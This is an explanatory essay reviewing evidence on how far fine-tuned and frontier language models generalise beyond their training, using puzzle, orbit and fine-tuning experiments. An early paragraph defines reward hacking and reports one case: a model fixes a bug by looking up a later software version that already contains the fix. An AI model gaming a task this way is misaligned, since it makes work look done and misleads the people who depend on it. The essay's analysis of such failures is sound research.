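# Generalisation failures in fine-tuned models and the limits of frontier AI

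## What is the claim, and what does it rest on?

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's ability to handle inputs that were not in its training data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from huge collections of text and then from smaller sets of chosen tasks. Researchers disagree about how far the resulting skills extend beyond that material. The disagreement matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because buyers want to use them for work they were not specifically trained to do.

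In September 2026, after AI systems had produced a headline result on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, Jay Kruer gave the sceptical answer bluntly in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*. He wrote that models generalise well only "within a small neighborhood of the specific tasks they've been trained on". In his view, small changes to a task, even within a class that training covered, lead to outright failure or reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing what its author intended. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the same software that already contains the fix. A researcher described this case to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around the AI labs for the research organisation Epoch AI.

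Kruer accepts that the labs have a general recipe for teaching a model almost any specific task with clearly defined levels of performance. He argues that the resulting models generalise poorly to neighbouring tasks, but he offers no experiment to support this. The closest the essay comes to evidence is the remark that software firms still hire weak engineers who would score far below the models on current benchmarks. Slow adoption would also explain this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that large firms are slow to adopt even tools that are easy to install, because of legal review, security permissions and the need to reorganise work. Kruer rejects that explanation, but hiring figures alone cannot show which of them is right.

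### How a model comes by its skills

Developers first pretrain a frontier model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Pretraining drove most progress from 2018 to 2023, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of tasks or examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that score well.

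RL works most simply on tasks where a fixed rule can check the result. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* names mathematics and code as the typical cases. Barber and Denain also describe the procedure for office work. A developer gives the model a copy of a spreadsheet program and an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region. The model tries many times. An automatic grader compares each result with a reference solution, and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts had in common. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores do not differ and the model learns nothing. Several people who build such tasks therefore want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. SFT has no such requirement because the model can imitate a single good example, so it is useful when good answers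 are easy to produce but reliable graders are hard to build.

The inputs that a model met in training, with how often each kind occurred, make up its training distribution. Coverage is how far the training data already contain tasks of the kind under test. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs of training and those the model meets later. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, give this a mathematical form. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the output that belongs to it. Then

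p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) gives how often each input turns up, and p(y | x) gives which output is right for that input. A shift has occurred if p(x, y) differs between training and test. The main kinds look like this in everyday use:

| Kind of shift | Example |
|---|---|
| New inputs | A model learned to tell good reviews of books from bad ones, and now gets reviews of blenders. |
| Longer problems | It learned to add up receipts with five items, and now gets one with fifty. |
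| New combinations | It learned to book trains and to cancel hotels, and a traveller asks it to cancel a train. |
| New wording | It learned to answer "What is 15% of 80?", and a diner asks how much to tip on a bill of 80 euros at 15%. |
| New goal | "Find me a flat" used to mean the cheapest one, and a new user means the quietest. |

Everything in the table except the new goal changes p(x) alone: unfamiliar requests arrive, but the right answer to each request is what it always was. With the new goal, the request is word for word the same and the right answer has moved. (If the user spells out that quiet matters more than price, the change is back in the input, where the model at least has a chance of reading it.)

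To test whether a model can handle a shift, researchers use a hold-out, a set of tasks kept out of training. The result depends heavily on which tasks they hold out. Hupkes and colleagues write that for decades the usual practice was to shuffle the data and split it at random, so the test contained new examples of the same kind as the training data. Scores on such tests rose quickly. On GLUE, a well-known set of language tasks, they went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, other studies kept finding that models with excellent scores failed when the test material differed in topic, length or phrasing. A stricter hold-out removes a whole kind of task from training, for instance by putting all the longer sentences in the test. Outsiders can rarely build one for a frontier model, because they do not know what its developer trained it on.

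Transfer is improvement on tasks that were absent from a given stage of training. Competence is narrow if it holds only for tasks close to the training, and broad if it extends to kinds of task that training did not cover. Jaggedness means that a model performs at expert level on some tasks but fails at others that people find easy. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a case to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* in November 2025. A model that does very well on hard tests fixes one bug in a program but introduces another, and when the user points out the new bug, it brings back the old one.

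None of these definitions says how close counts as "close". In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 argues that generalisation is a matter of how far a model can extrapolate correctly from what it has seen, and that people talk past one another because each has a different distance in mind. Kruer's "small neighborhood" has no specified size either.

### The argument in four premises

Kruer gives his thesis without its workings. A full version of the argument needs something like the following:

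1. Models tuned on a well-defined task fail just outside it.
2. Frontier models learn in the same way and so share the weakness.
3. The successes of frontier models lie close to their training.
4. Each new kind of work will therefore need its own training and its own specification.

Experiments can test the claim about tuned models most directly, because a researcher who does the tuning knows what went into it. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that existing RL methods scored well on benchmarks but struggled in stress tests with distribution shifts, changes in difficulty and counterfactual problems, which require reasoning from an altered assumption.

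Applying the claim to frontier models assumes that they are trained in similar ways to smaller fine-tuned models, and they are. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, describes pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called RL on automatically checkable rewards the major new stage of 2025. But two models can go through the same stages and still have different weaknesses. A small model tuned on a single kind of puzzle has seen far less variety than a frontier model, and variety may determine how well a skill generalises.

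Sutskever thinks the weakness persists despite the difference in scale. He told Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem there is and then generate variations on them. The comparison illustrates how a very able system could be narrow, but it doesn't include any measurements. When Patel asked what the second student has that the first lacks, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor.

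The argument needs the premise that successes lie close to training, because otherwise every impressive result from a frontier model would count against the two premises before it. Sutskever supports this premise by arguing that teams that design RL tasks want good scores on release day and so take inspiration from the public tests, which makes the scores overstate the model's ability. Kruer regards pure mathematics as the most favourable case for this kind of training. Both points are plausible, but the argument risks becoming circular. If nobody says beforehand which tasks count as close to training, a critic can call any success close once it has happened, and when the training data is secret there is often no way to check.

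The labs' spending on practice tasks does not show that each kind of work must be trained separately, or even that the labs believe it. They do buy tasks domain by domain, from expense reports to customer databases. Barber and Denain heard that prices were mostly $200 to $2,000 per task, and they cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year. Patel asked Amodei why a lab would pay for lessons in particular office programs if the model will soon learn them on the job. Kruer would also count the cost of experts who can specify the work exactly. But a lab that wanted variety for its own sake would buy much the same mix of tasks.

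### How strong a conclusion?

"Frontier models do not generalise" can mean that they sometimes fail outside their training data, that they usually do, or that the current method of building them cannot overcome the problem. Kruer's thesis about small neighbourhoods is the second claim, but he shifts to the third when he writes that firms will be unable to adopt fully autonomous AI for "structural reasons seemingly endemic to current architectures".

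One well-documented case is enough to show that frontier models sometimes fail, and Epoch AI provides one. It had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex card game, up to 30 times. It gave them the rulebook, a card database and a map, and told them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. An expert human scores 20 out of 21. All three models stayed far below that and showed almost no sign of improving with practice. The test covered only one game, and newer models have since come out.

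The claim that the models *usually* fail on unfamiliar tasks is about a rate, so testing it requires counting the tasks they attempt as well as the ones they fail. The unfamiliar tasks would have to be sampled before anyone knew how the models do on them, and the results compared with those on familiar tasks of equal difficulty. Without that comparison, failures caused by difficulty could be mistaken for failures caused by unfamiliarity. A list of striking failures can't establish the rate, however long it is, because people collect failures for being striking.

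More failures in this year's models would not establish the claim about the method either. That would take either an argument from how training works, showing why broader data or more computation would not fix the weakness, or a long record of models failing just as often outside the training distribution as training grows broader. Kruer offers neither. His reasons concern the cost of specifying and reviewing work, which would make a narrow model expensive to use but does not explain why it must stay narrow. Sutskever calls the gap between models and people very fundamental, but he says in the same interview that he thinks better generalisation can be achieved, since human beings are proof that it is possible. He expects it to take a machine learning principle that he declined to discuss.

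### The case that breadth cures narrowness

Amodei starts from an observation Kruer would accept, that narrow training gives narrow skill, but draws the opposite lesson. OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early language model, on a limited body of literary text, and he recalls that getting better at that text did little for its performance on other kinds. The company then trained GPT-2 on a broad scrape of web pages, and the model began to generalise. He remembers giving it a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a rough linear regression on figures it had never seen. He told Patel that RL is now going the same way, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks. On this view, a lab buys spreadsheet tasks for training for the same reason it once collected web pages. It can't cover every skill, but it doesn't need to, because once training is broad enough the model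 picks up skills it wasn't trained on.

There is a plausible mechanism for this. Karpathy observed that models under RL learn to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches, habits that aren't specific to any one task. A researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted training tasks to draw on common skills for much the same reason. A founder in the same business told them that mathematics tasks transfer less well than others. This is a concern because early RL training favoured mathematics, but it also implies that other tasks transfer better.

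Amodei reported no experiment either, and he runs a company whose value depends on his being right. His GPT-2 example is about pretraining, and whether RL will follow the same pattern is the question in dispute. In *Corecraft*, Mehta (2026) provides more direct evidence by training the model GLM 4.6 with RL in a realistic simulation of a customer support department. After one pass through the training tasks, the model's success rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. That is a solid gain from a single environment, but the model still failed more than three in five held-out tasks, and improving at customer support does not by itself mean it would improve at accountancy.

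Patel asked Amodei why the labs care so much about tasks a grader can check if they believe in generalisation. Amodei answered that models already generalise substantially from checkable to uncheckable work, which is why he is almost sure of the rest. He had a little doubt about tasks like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, where he could imagine the generalisation being only partial.

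The same side has an explanation for why failures never seem to run out. Whenever models become capable at something, shash42 points out, people begin to use them for new problems, which expose new failures. Users would keep meeting failures at a steady rate even if the failures were local and old ones kept getting fixed. In coding, according to the same account, models already do well on many requests outside their training, especially those that combine familiar elements. Barber and Denain likewise found that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the preceding year, though the people they interviewed still ranked it among their main worries.

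The card game result fits poorly with this view. Amodei says that models are very good at learning and adapting within a long context (the text they can take in at one time), and thirty rounds with a rulebook and notes should have been a fair test of this. He could reply that training was not yet broad enough. That may be true, but the same reply could explain any failure, just as calling every success "near" could explain any success.

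The two sides differ more clearly in what they predict for tasks left out of training. Suppose a lab adds a thousand kinds of office work to a model's training but leaves out legal drafting. If Kruer is right, the model's legal drafting will stay roughly where it was until someone builds tasks and graders for it, whereas if Amodei is right, it will improve even without them.

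## What happens when a model trained on one task meets a slightly different one?

To test how well a trained skill generalises, a researcher can train a small model from scratch on a single task, so that no other training can affect the results. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) does this with the 15-puzzle, in which a player orders fifteen numbered tiles on a four-by-four grid by sliding one tile at a time into the empty square.

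### The 15-puzzle

Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence using 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 symbols give the starting board, square by square. Each symbol after that stands for the next tile to slide, and the full stop marks a solved puzzle. An ordinary algorithm, the "teacher", solved a million random boards, and a small GPT (the type of network behind ChatGPT) learned to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences. The model plays by continuing the sentence from a board's 16 symbols.

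On 3,000 new random boards, the model played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996. It solved two more by a different route and failed on the last two. Memorisation can't explain this, because the puzzle has about 10.5 trillion (16!/2) arrangements and training had covered roughly one in ten million.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also lost on an already solved board, where the right continuation was an immediate full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so a user checking its confidence would have had no warning.

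These boards are easy for a person but extremely rare in the training data. Most random boards need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution. A set of a million random starting boards therefore has about a 70% chance of containing none. This result fits Kruer's claim that models work only in a "small neighborhood" of their training, although a human player would not expect the easiest boards to fall outside it.

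Each of the million training solutions ends by passing through nearly solved boards, so the model had practised making the last move a million times, and it did so correctly on almost all of its test boards. But it had almost certainly never been given a nearly solved board as the starting board. In training, such a board was only implied by a scrambled board and a long list of moves. The first sixteen symbols always showed a scrambled board, and the next symbol was always the first move of a long solution. A full stop could have appeared there only if the teacher had drawn the solved board at random, which had a chance of about one in ten million over the whole training set.

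The model therefore chooses the right move when a position comes at the end of a game and a wrong one when the same position comes at the start, even though the correct move is the same. A player who worked out the current board and chose a move based only on that would not show this difference. The model may never work out the whole board, or it may do so and still let its choice depend on how far into the sentence it is; the results are compatible with both. Either way, its method gives the right move on the boards the teacher supplied but does not work for the puzzle in general.

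### New combinations of familiar steps

In the 15-puzzle, unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in several ways at once. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built an artificial environment called DataAlchemy in which they could change one thing at a time. They used it to study chain of thought, the working a language model writes out before its answer.

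The problems consist of short strings of letters and two operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z, so APPL becomes NCCY. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem names two operations, and the model has to write the string as it stands after the first and then the final answer. There are four possible combinations:

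| Operations | After the first step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, then shift | NCCY | CCYN |
| Shift, then rotate | PPLA | CCYN |
| Shift, then shift | PPLA | PLAP |
| Rotate, then rotate | NCCY | APPL |

When the models were tested on the same combinations they had trained on, they got both the working and the answer right 100% of the time. When they trained on the first three rows and were tested on the fourth, which requires rotating twice, they did so 0.01% of the time, even though their training had included rotation as both the first and the second step.

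The first step was correct in every case, so the errors came from the second. Zhao and colleagues give an example from a model trained only on rotating and then shifting. When told to rotate HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC, but then shifted this to HFCU, as it had been trained to do, instead of rotating it back to HUSP.

Zhao and colleagues attribute even the 0.01% of correct answers to coincidence. On some strings, a model that applies the wrong operation still gets the right answer. For example, rotating ANAN twice gives ANAN, and so does rotating it once and then shifting it. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 strings of four letters, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the reported figure.

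A right answer can mislead in the same way on a much larger scale. Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order, as the first two rows of the table show. When a model trained only on rotating and then shifting was told to shift and then rotate, it got every answer right, but the steps it wrote out were wrong every time. Grading only the answers would have shown perfect transfer.

The design of the test explains much of the failure on the fourth row. In the three training rows, a shift always follows a rotation in first place. The rules "carry out the second operation named" and "after a rotation, shift" therefore fit the training data equally well, and only the missing row could distinguish them. A person would pick the first rule without thinking, because people know what instructions are for, but the model had only the examples. With ten operations, there would be a hundred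 ordered pairs, and a rotation could come before any of the ten operations, so the second rule would no longer fit. Zhao and colleagues added a third operation, which reverses the string, but they again left out one combination from a set of four, and complete solutions stayed below 10%.

They also trained models on the letters A to M and tested them on N to Z. This is hardly a fair test of rotation, since nothing in the training shows which letter N should become. But shifting requires no knowledge of the letters, and the models failed at that too. When asked to shift NNNQ, one model wrote AACE, which contains only letters from its training range.

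### Changes in length and format

Models trained only on four-letter strings solved no problems with strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ to rotate and then shift, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV, dropping a letter to match the length of its training strings. Models also failed when the number of steps changed. A model trained only on problems with two rotations still wrote out two steps when told to rotate once.

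Packing several training examples together and cutting the text into blocks did help with length. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the resulting variety of lengths in the training data. Padding every example with blank symbols to the same total size made no difference.

In the format tests, accuracy fell steadily as more of the problem's symbols were inserted, deleted or replaced. Insertions did the most damage, and changes to the letters or the named operations reduced accuracy far more than changes to the rest of the prompt. These results are weak evidence of how a model copes with a harmless rewording, because deleting a letter also changes the length of the string, and deleting an operation changes the question. The drop in accuracy therefore partly repeats the result of the length tests.

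All of these models started from scratch, the largest with 3 billion adjustable parameters. To see whether earlier learning would help, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models that already knew a great deal of language and code, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Before fine-tuning, both answered the letter problems at random. Afterwards the results looked like this:

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
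| Same kind of problem as in fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of practised operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One step where fine-tuning always had two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% of symbols altered | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% of symbols altered | 1.09% | 0.22% |

General pretraining did not prevent either model from failing. The only partial exception is LLaMA's 8.52% on new combinations, which is far more than lucky guesses would produce, and the larger Qwen did not match it. Zhao and colleagues treat both results as the same collapse and do not explain the difference between them.

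The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 training steps with 128 examples in each, or about three million examples in all. In the test of step numbers, every training example had exactly two steps, so the model was rewarded for always writing two steps and never penalised for doing so when a problem has only one. The result is good evidence of how heavy fine-tuning on one template affects a capable model, but whether it applies to frontier models is a separate question.

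### How little it takes to repair the failure

The failures took little data to fix. Zhao and colleagues added examples of the missing combination to the fine-tuning data and found that accuracy rose quickly once these made up about 0.00015 of the total, or roughly one example in 6,700. For unfamiliar strings of letters, accuracy also recovered quickly if the added examples closely resembled the test strings, but it levelled off at a low value when they differed in three places.

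In their view, this kind of fine-tuning is a patch that slightly extends the range of cases a model has covered, and a developer who relies on it will have to keep patching. That is close to Kruer's prediction that each new kind of work will need its own training. But the small number of examples suggests that the model could already rotate and shift strings, since so few examples could not have taught it to do so from nothing across hundreds of thousands of cases. Instead, it learned from them that the second instruction matters. Missing that information is a milder problem than lacking the ability, and the number of examples needed to supply it may be a useful measure.

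In practice, someone has to know which training examples are missing before they can add them. In DataAlchemy, the experimenters had removed one of four combinations themselves, so they knew which one to put back. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork learns about the gap only when the model makes a mistake, and it may miss the mistake if the reasoning is wrong but the answer happens to be right.

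### Does the theorem explain the results?

Zhao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the pattern. Let the loss be a score for how wrong an answer is, between 0 and some maximum B. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2B · Δ + B · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here R_test is the expected loss on test problems, R_train is the average loss on the n training examples, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same input.

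The formula gives an upper bound on the error. The bound rises with Δ, but the error itself need not, so the theorem cannot show that a model *will* fail far from its training. Once Δ reaches one half, the bound is also uninformative, because the middle term alone is already B and the loss can never exceed B. In the test with a new combination, "rotate, then rotate" has probability 0 in training and 1 in the test, so Δ is 1. Δ is also 1 when a model trained on four-letter strings is tested on five-letter ones. The theorem is meant to explain these experiments, but it doesn't narrow the range of possible errors in either of them.

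The proof has a more serious flaw. Its last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random quantities. The inequality applies to the losses of a model fixed before the data are drawn, but in the appendix, Zhao and colleagues apply it to the trained model's losses on its own training examples. That model was selected because its losses on those examples were small, so their average is not a fair estimate of its loss in general.

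For the 15-puzzle, one counterexample is a program that stores the million training boards with their solutions and gives up on every other board. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, then B is 1. The program's training error is zero, and new random boards come from the same distribution, so Δ is also zero. With n at one million and δ at 5%, the formula bounds the program's error on new boards at about 0.12%, but the program would fail on all but one board in ten million. The theorem as stated is therefore false for a model trained on the same data used to measure its error. The usual fix is to add a term for how many different models training could have produced, or to measure the error on fresh examples, as Bhatia did with the 3,000 test boards.

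A second theorem in the appendix does predict failure, with the chance of success falling exponentially as a problem contains more unfamiliar parts. But its proof assumes the point at issue, that each unfamiliar letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one. This doesn't affect the experimental results, but they remain observations about particular models, with no general law yet to support them.

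### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The 15-puzzle model treated the same position differently depending on how it was presented. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this kind of inconsistency. They use *state* to mean the facts that determine what happens next, such as the arrangement of the pieces in a board game, or the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies in a solar system. A model that has learned to work with the state should keep using it when it learns something new. To test this, they fine-tuned models on many small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the state, then examined each model's predictions for cases whose answers it had not been given.

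In games and puzzles with a limited number of states, this gives two scores. The first is high if a model gives the same answer for two inputs in the same state, and the second is high if it tends to give different answers for inputs in different states. The second is necessary because a model could get a perfect score on the first by giving the same answer for every input.

Vafa and colleagues tested this on the board game Othello with models that had learned from 20 million games. About 90% or more of the moves these models ranked first were legal. Yet a transformer (the type of network used in GPT) scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, while the same network with no Othello training scored 0.71. The trained transformer was also worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart. Training did raise the first score for the four other types of network in the study. When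 the researchers trained models to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The models had kept as much of the board as they needed to name a legal move, which was roughly all they had been trained to do.

Models with better scores were also better at learning new Othello tasks, such as identifying which colour has more pieces on the board.

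In the best-known result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. For systems that were not in its training data, it predicted each planet's next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

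The model did badly. To find out what law its answers implied, researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. The same program found the correct law every time when run on the answers of a comparison method that was given the true state.

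Part of that comparison was unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a model given only the orbit can hardly work out a force that depends on the mass, whereas the comparison method was given the masses. Two other results avoid this problem. In a test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels out the planet's mass, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, where both bodies move noticeably, so their masses can be inferred from the motion. The formula it implied, m₁/eʳ, decreases with distance, as it should, but is still wrong.

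*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, traced much of the problem to how the data had entered the model. The original model received positions as symbols rather than numbers, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 bins and each bin given its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two random words. Even after 20 billion symbols of training, the model represented space imprecisely, and positions read off from its internal representation of the symbols matched the true ones with an R² of about 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can make little use of a law based on distance.

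Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the positions as plain numbers and added a little noise in training so that small errors would not build up. What the model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With the last 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it encoded the force almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Newton's laws can be used to calculate the next position from just two successive ones, while fitting an ellipse takes more points.

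The model with the longer context had found a real regularity, the elliptical orbits that Johannes Kepler described decades before Newton explained them. It also predicted orbits more accurately than the model that encoded the force, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so training for prediction gave it no reason to learn the force instead. This result weakens the idea that transformers cannot find such laws, but the original warning still holds. Near-perfect predictions did not show which regularity a model had learned, and the difference appeared only when the task changed. Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation than the original, and they only speculate that the force-based model would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

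### When varied training gives a general solution

In each of these experiments, the training data allowed a narrow solution. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a rule from examples in its prompt without further training. They made the model's training gradually more varied and looked for the point at which it stopped learning the narrow solution.

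Each task is a hidden list of ten weights, *w*. The prompt shows inputs *x*, also lists of ten numbers, each with its output *y*, where

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

The model has to use up to 50 examples to predict the output for the last input. Every *w* has length 1, so the possible tasks are the points on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. During training, the hidden *w* always came from a cap around one pole of the sphere. Goddard and colleagues trained twelve models on caps ranging from 15 degrees, where the tasks are much alike, to 180 degrees, the whole sphere. They tested each model on tasks from every part of the sphere.

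Models trained on tasks from a cap narrower than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside it and worse on tasks outside. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where they had no training tasks. The threshold stayed at about 120 degrees for networks of two, three and ten layers, but rose to about 135 degrees when the outputs contained random errors. A similar switch appeared in a classification task and in tasks with curved relationships.

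This result is an exception to the idea that distance from the training data decides success. When outputs are error-free, the examples in a prompt determine *w* exactly, so a prompt from the opposite pole could never have occurred in training, and the total variation distance is again 1. Models at that distance failed almost completely in DataAlchemy, but the models here succeeded.

In ten dimensions, the 120-degree cap covers about 94% of the sphere, and every task outside it is the mirror image of one inside (the same weights with the signs reversed). Models near the threshold were therefore filling a fairly small gap. But neither the coverage nor the mirror images explain where the threshold lies. In three dimensions, the same cap covers only 75% of the sphere, and the switch still comes at about 120 degrees. A 90-degree cap already contains the mirror image of every task outside it,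 yet models with caps just above that size had not become general.

The DataAlchemy models had also been trained on three quarters of the possible combinations, but this did not help them generalise. The results probably differ because a simple wrong rule fitted all of the DataAlchemy training data, whereas such a rule is less likely to fit tasks drawn from a wide cap. If so, the share of tasks that training covers is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise, and it is more useful to check whether the training data rule out simple wrong rules. Goddard and colleagues did not test this explanation.

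They found that the number of tasks matters as well as the spread. They varied both across another 480 models, using between 4 and 2,048 tasks. With too few tasks, a model memorised them and failed on new ones, even from the same cap. With many similar tasks, it could handle new ones only inside the cap, and with many varied tasks, it could handle new ones everywhere.

When the prompt held only a few examples, the narrow models made better predictions inside their cap than least squares, the standard general method, because their training had already narrowed down where *w* would be. A good learner should use such data this way. A statistically ideal predictor for the training distribution would assign zero probability to tasks outside the cap and always choose a *w* inside it. By the same reasoning, the narrowness of the 15-puzzle model is not a defect of learning, because practically every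 game does start with a scrambled board.

More variety in training did not help with every kind of change. Goddard and colleagues changed only which *w* the model had to find. They cite other groups' studies in which transformers failed when the inputs *x* came from a different range, and suspect that the training inputs had been too uniform. In their own trial, more varied inputs brought a noisy improvement. They also cite work in which the relationship between inputs and outputs changed after training, and transformers largely failed even though their training tasks had been diverse.

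## Does fine-tuning improve tasks that were left out of training?

The models that failed on letter puzzles and nearly solved boards had all been trained to imitate finished examples. Frontier models are also trained with reinforcement learning. If imitation is what makes a model generalise poorly, those failures are weak evidence about models trained in both ways.

### Imitation against trial and error

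*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model that takes in text and images. One task was a card game in which the model gets four cards and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each card's number once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new rule.

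The other task was to follow written directions through a city. In training, the model used compass directions such as "northeast" to turn, and in the test it had to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right". Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw, from black card suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. They first trained the model with SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT. They gave both methods equal computation in the experiments where the rules changed.

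| Change between training and test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards given as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, cards given as a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New turning commands, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New turning commands, streets shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
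| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows with new turning commands count single correct steps, and the card rows count solved hands.

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is the most telling result, because SFT removed the model's existing ability to navigate by left and right. All the SFT examples used compass directions, so nothing in them discouraged the model from answering "northeast" whatever the prompt asked for. RL used the same compass-only tasks and did no such damage. A likely reason is that RL changes a model less. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) cites measurements in which models stayed closer to their starting point after RL than after SFT. RL strengthens answers that the model already gives, so it leaves more of its other abilities in place.

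If so, much of RL's advantage comes from preserving old abilities rather than teaching new ones. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that many comparisons of the two methods measure only how well old abilities are preserved. In the card game, where the model had little existing ability, RL added about three points under the new values, and the model still failed on 85% of hands.

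Even this gain depended on feedback from a checking program, which responded to each answer, after which the model could try again. RL improved play under the new values by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round.

RL also needed SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the model rambled and the scoring program could not find an answer. Too much SFT beforehand also caused problems, because the model kept playing by the old card values and RL could not correct this.

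Later work has found the same advantage for RL on other tasks. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that RL consistently beat SFT at translating legal texts, and cites a study of medical questions in which RL scored 8 points higher on unfamiliar material. Other researchers try to close the gap by improving SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the training examples, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives less weight to the parts of an example to which the model assigns low probability.

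### Giving imitation as much data

Comparisons between RL and SFT have often been uneven. In a typical RL run, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, while in SFT it sees one worked solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected this imbalance in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems and twelve other reasoning tests, in subjects such as science and planning.

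RL raised the average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on the other tests. Hou and colleagues then matched the SFT data to what the RL run had used, in three ways:

- one correct solution for each problem that the model had solved during RL, about 10,000 examples;
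- as many correct solutions as the model had produced during RL, about 39,000;
- as many attempts as the model had made during RL, right and wrong, about 138,000.

SFT came close to RL on the other tests with 39,000 examples and matched it with 138,000. Imitating wrong attempts helped, perhaps because many of their steps are correct. The best mixture did better than RL.

Hou and colleagues think the larger training sets help because they contain rarer methods. They had a language model label the method used in each solution and counted 138 methods, most of them rare. The larger sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and more successfully on tests outside mathematics. This fits Goddard and colleagues' finding that more varied training tasks lead to a more general solution.

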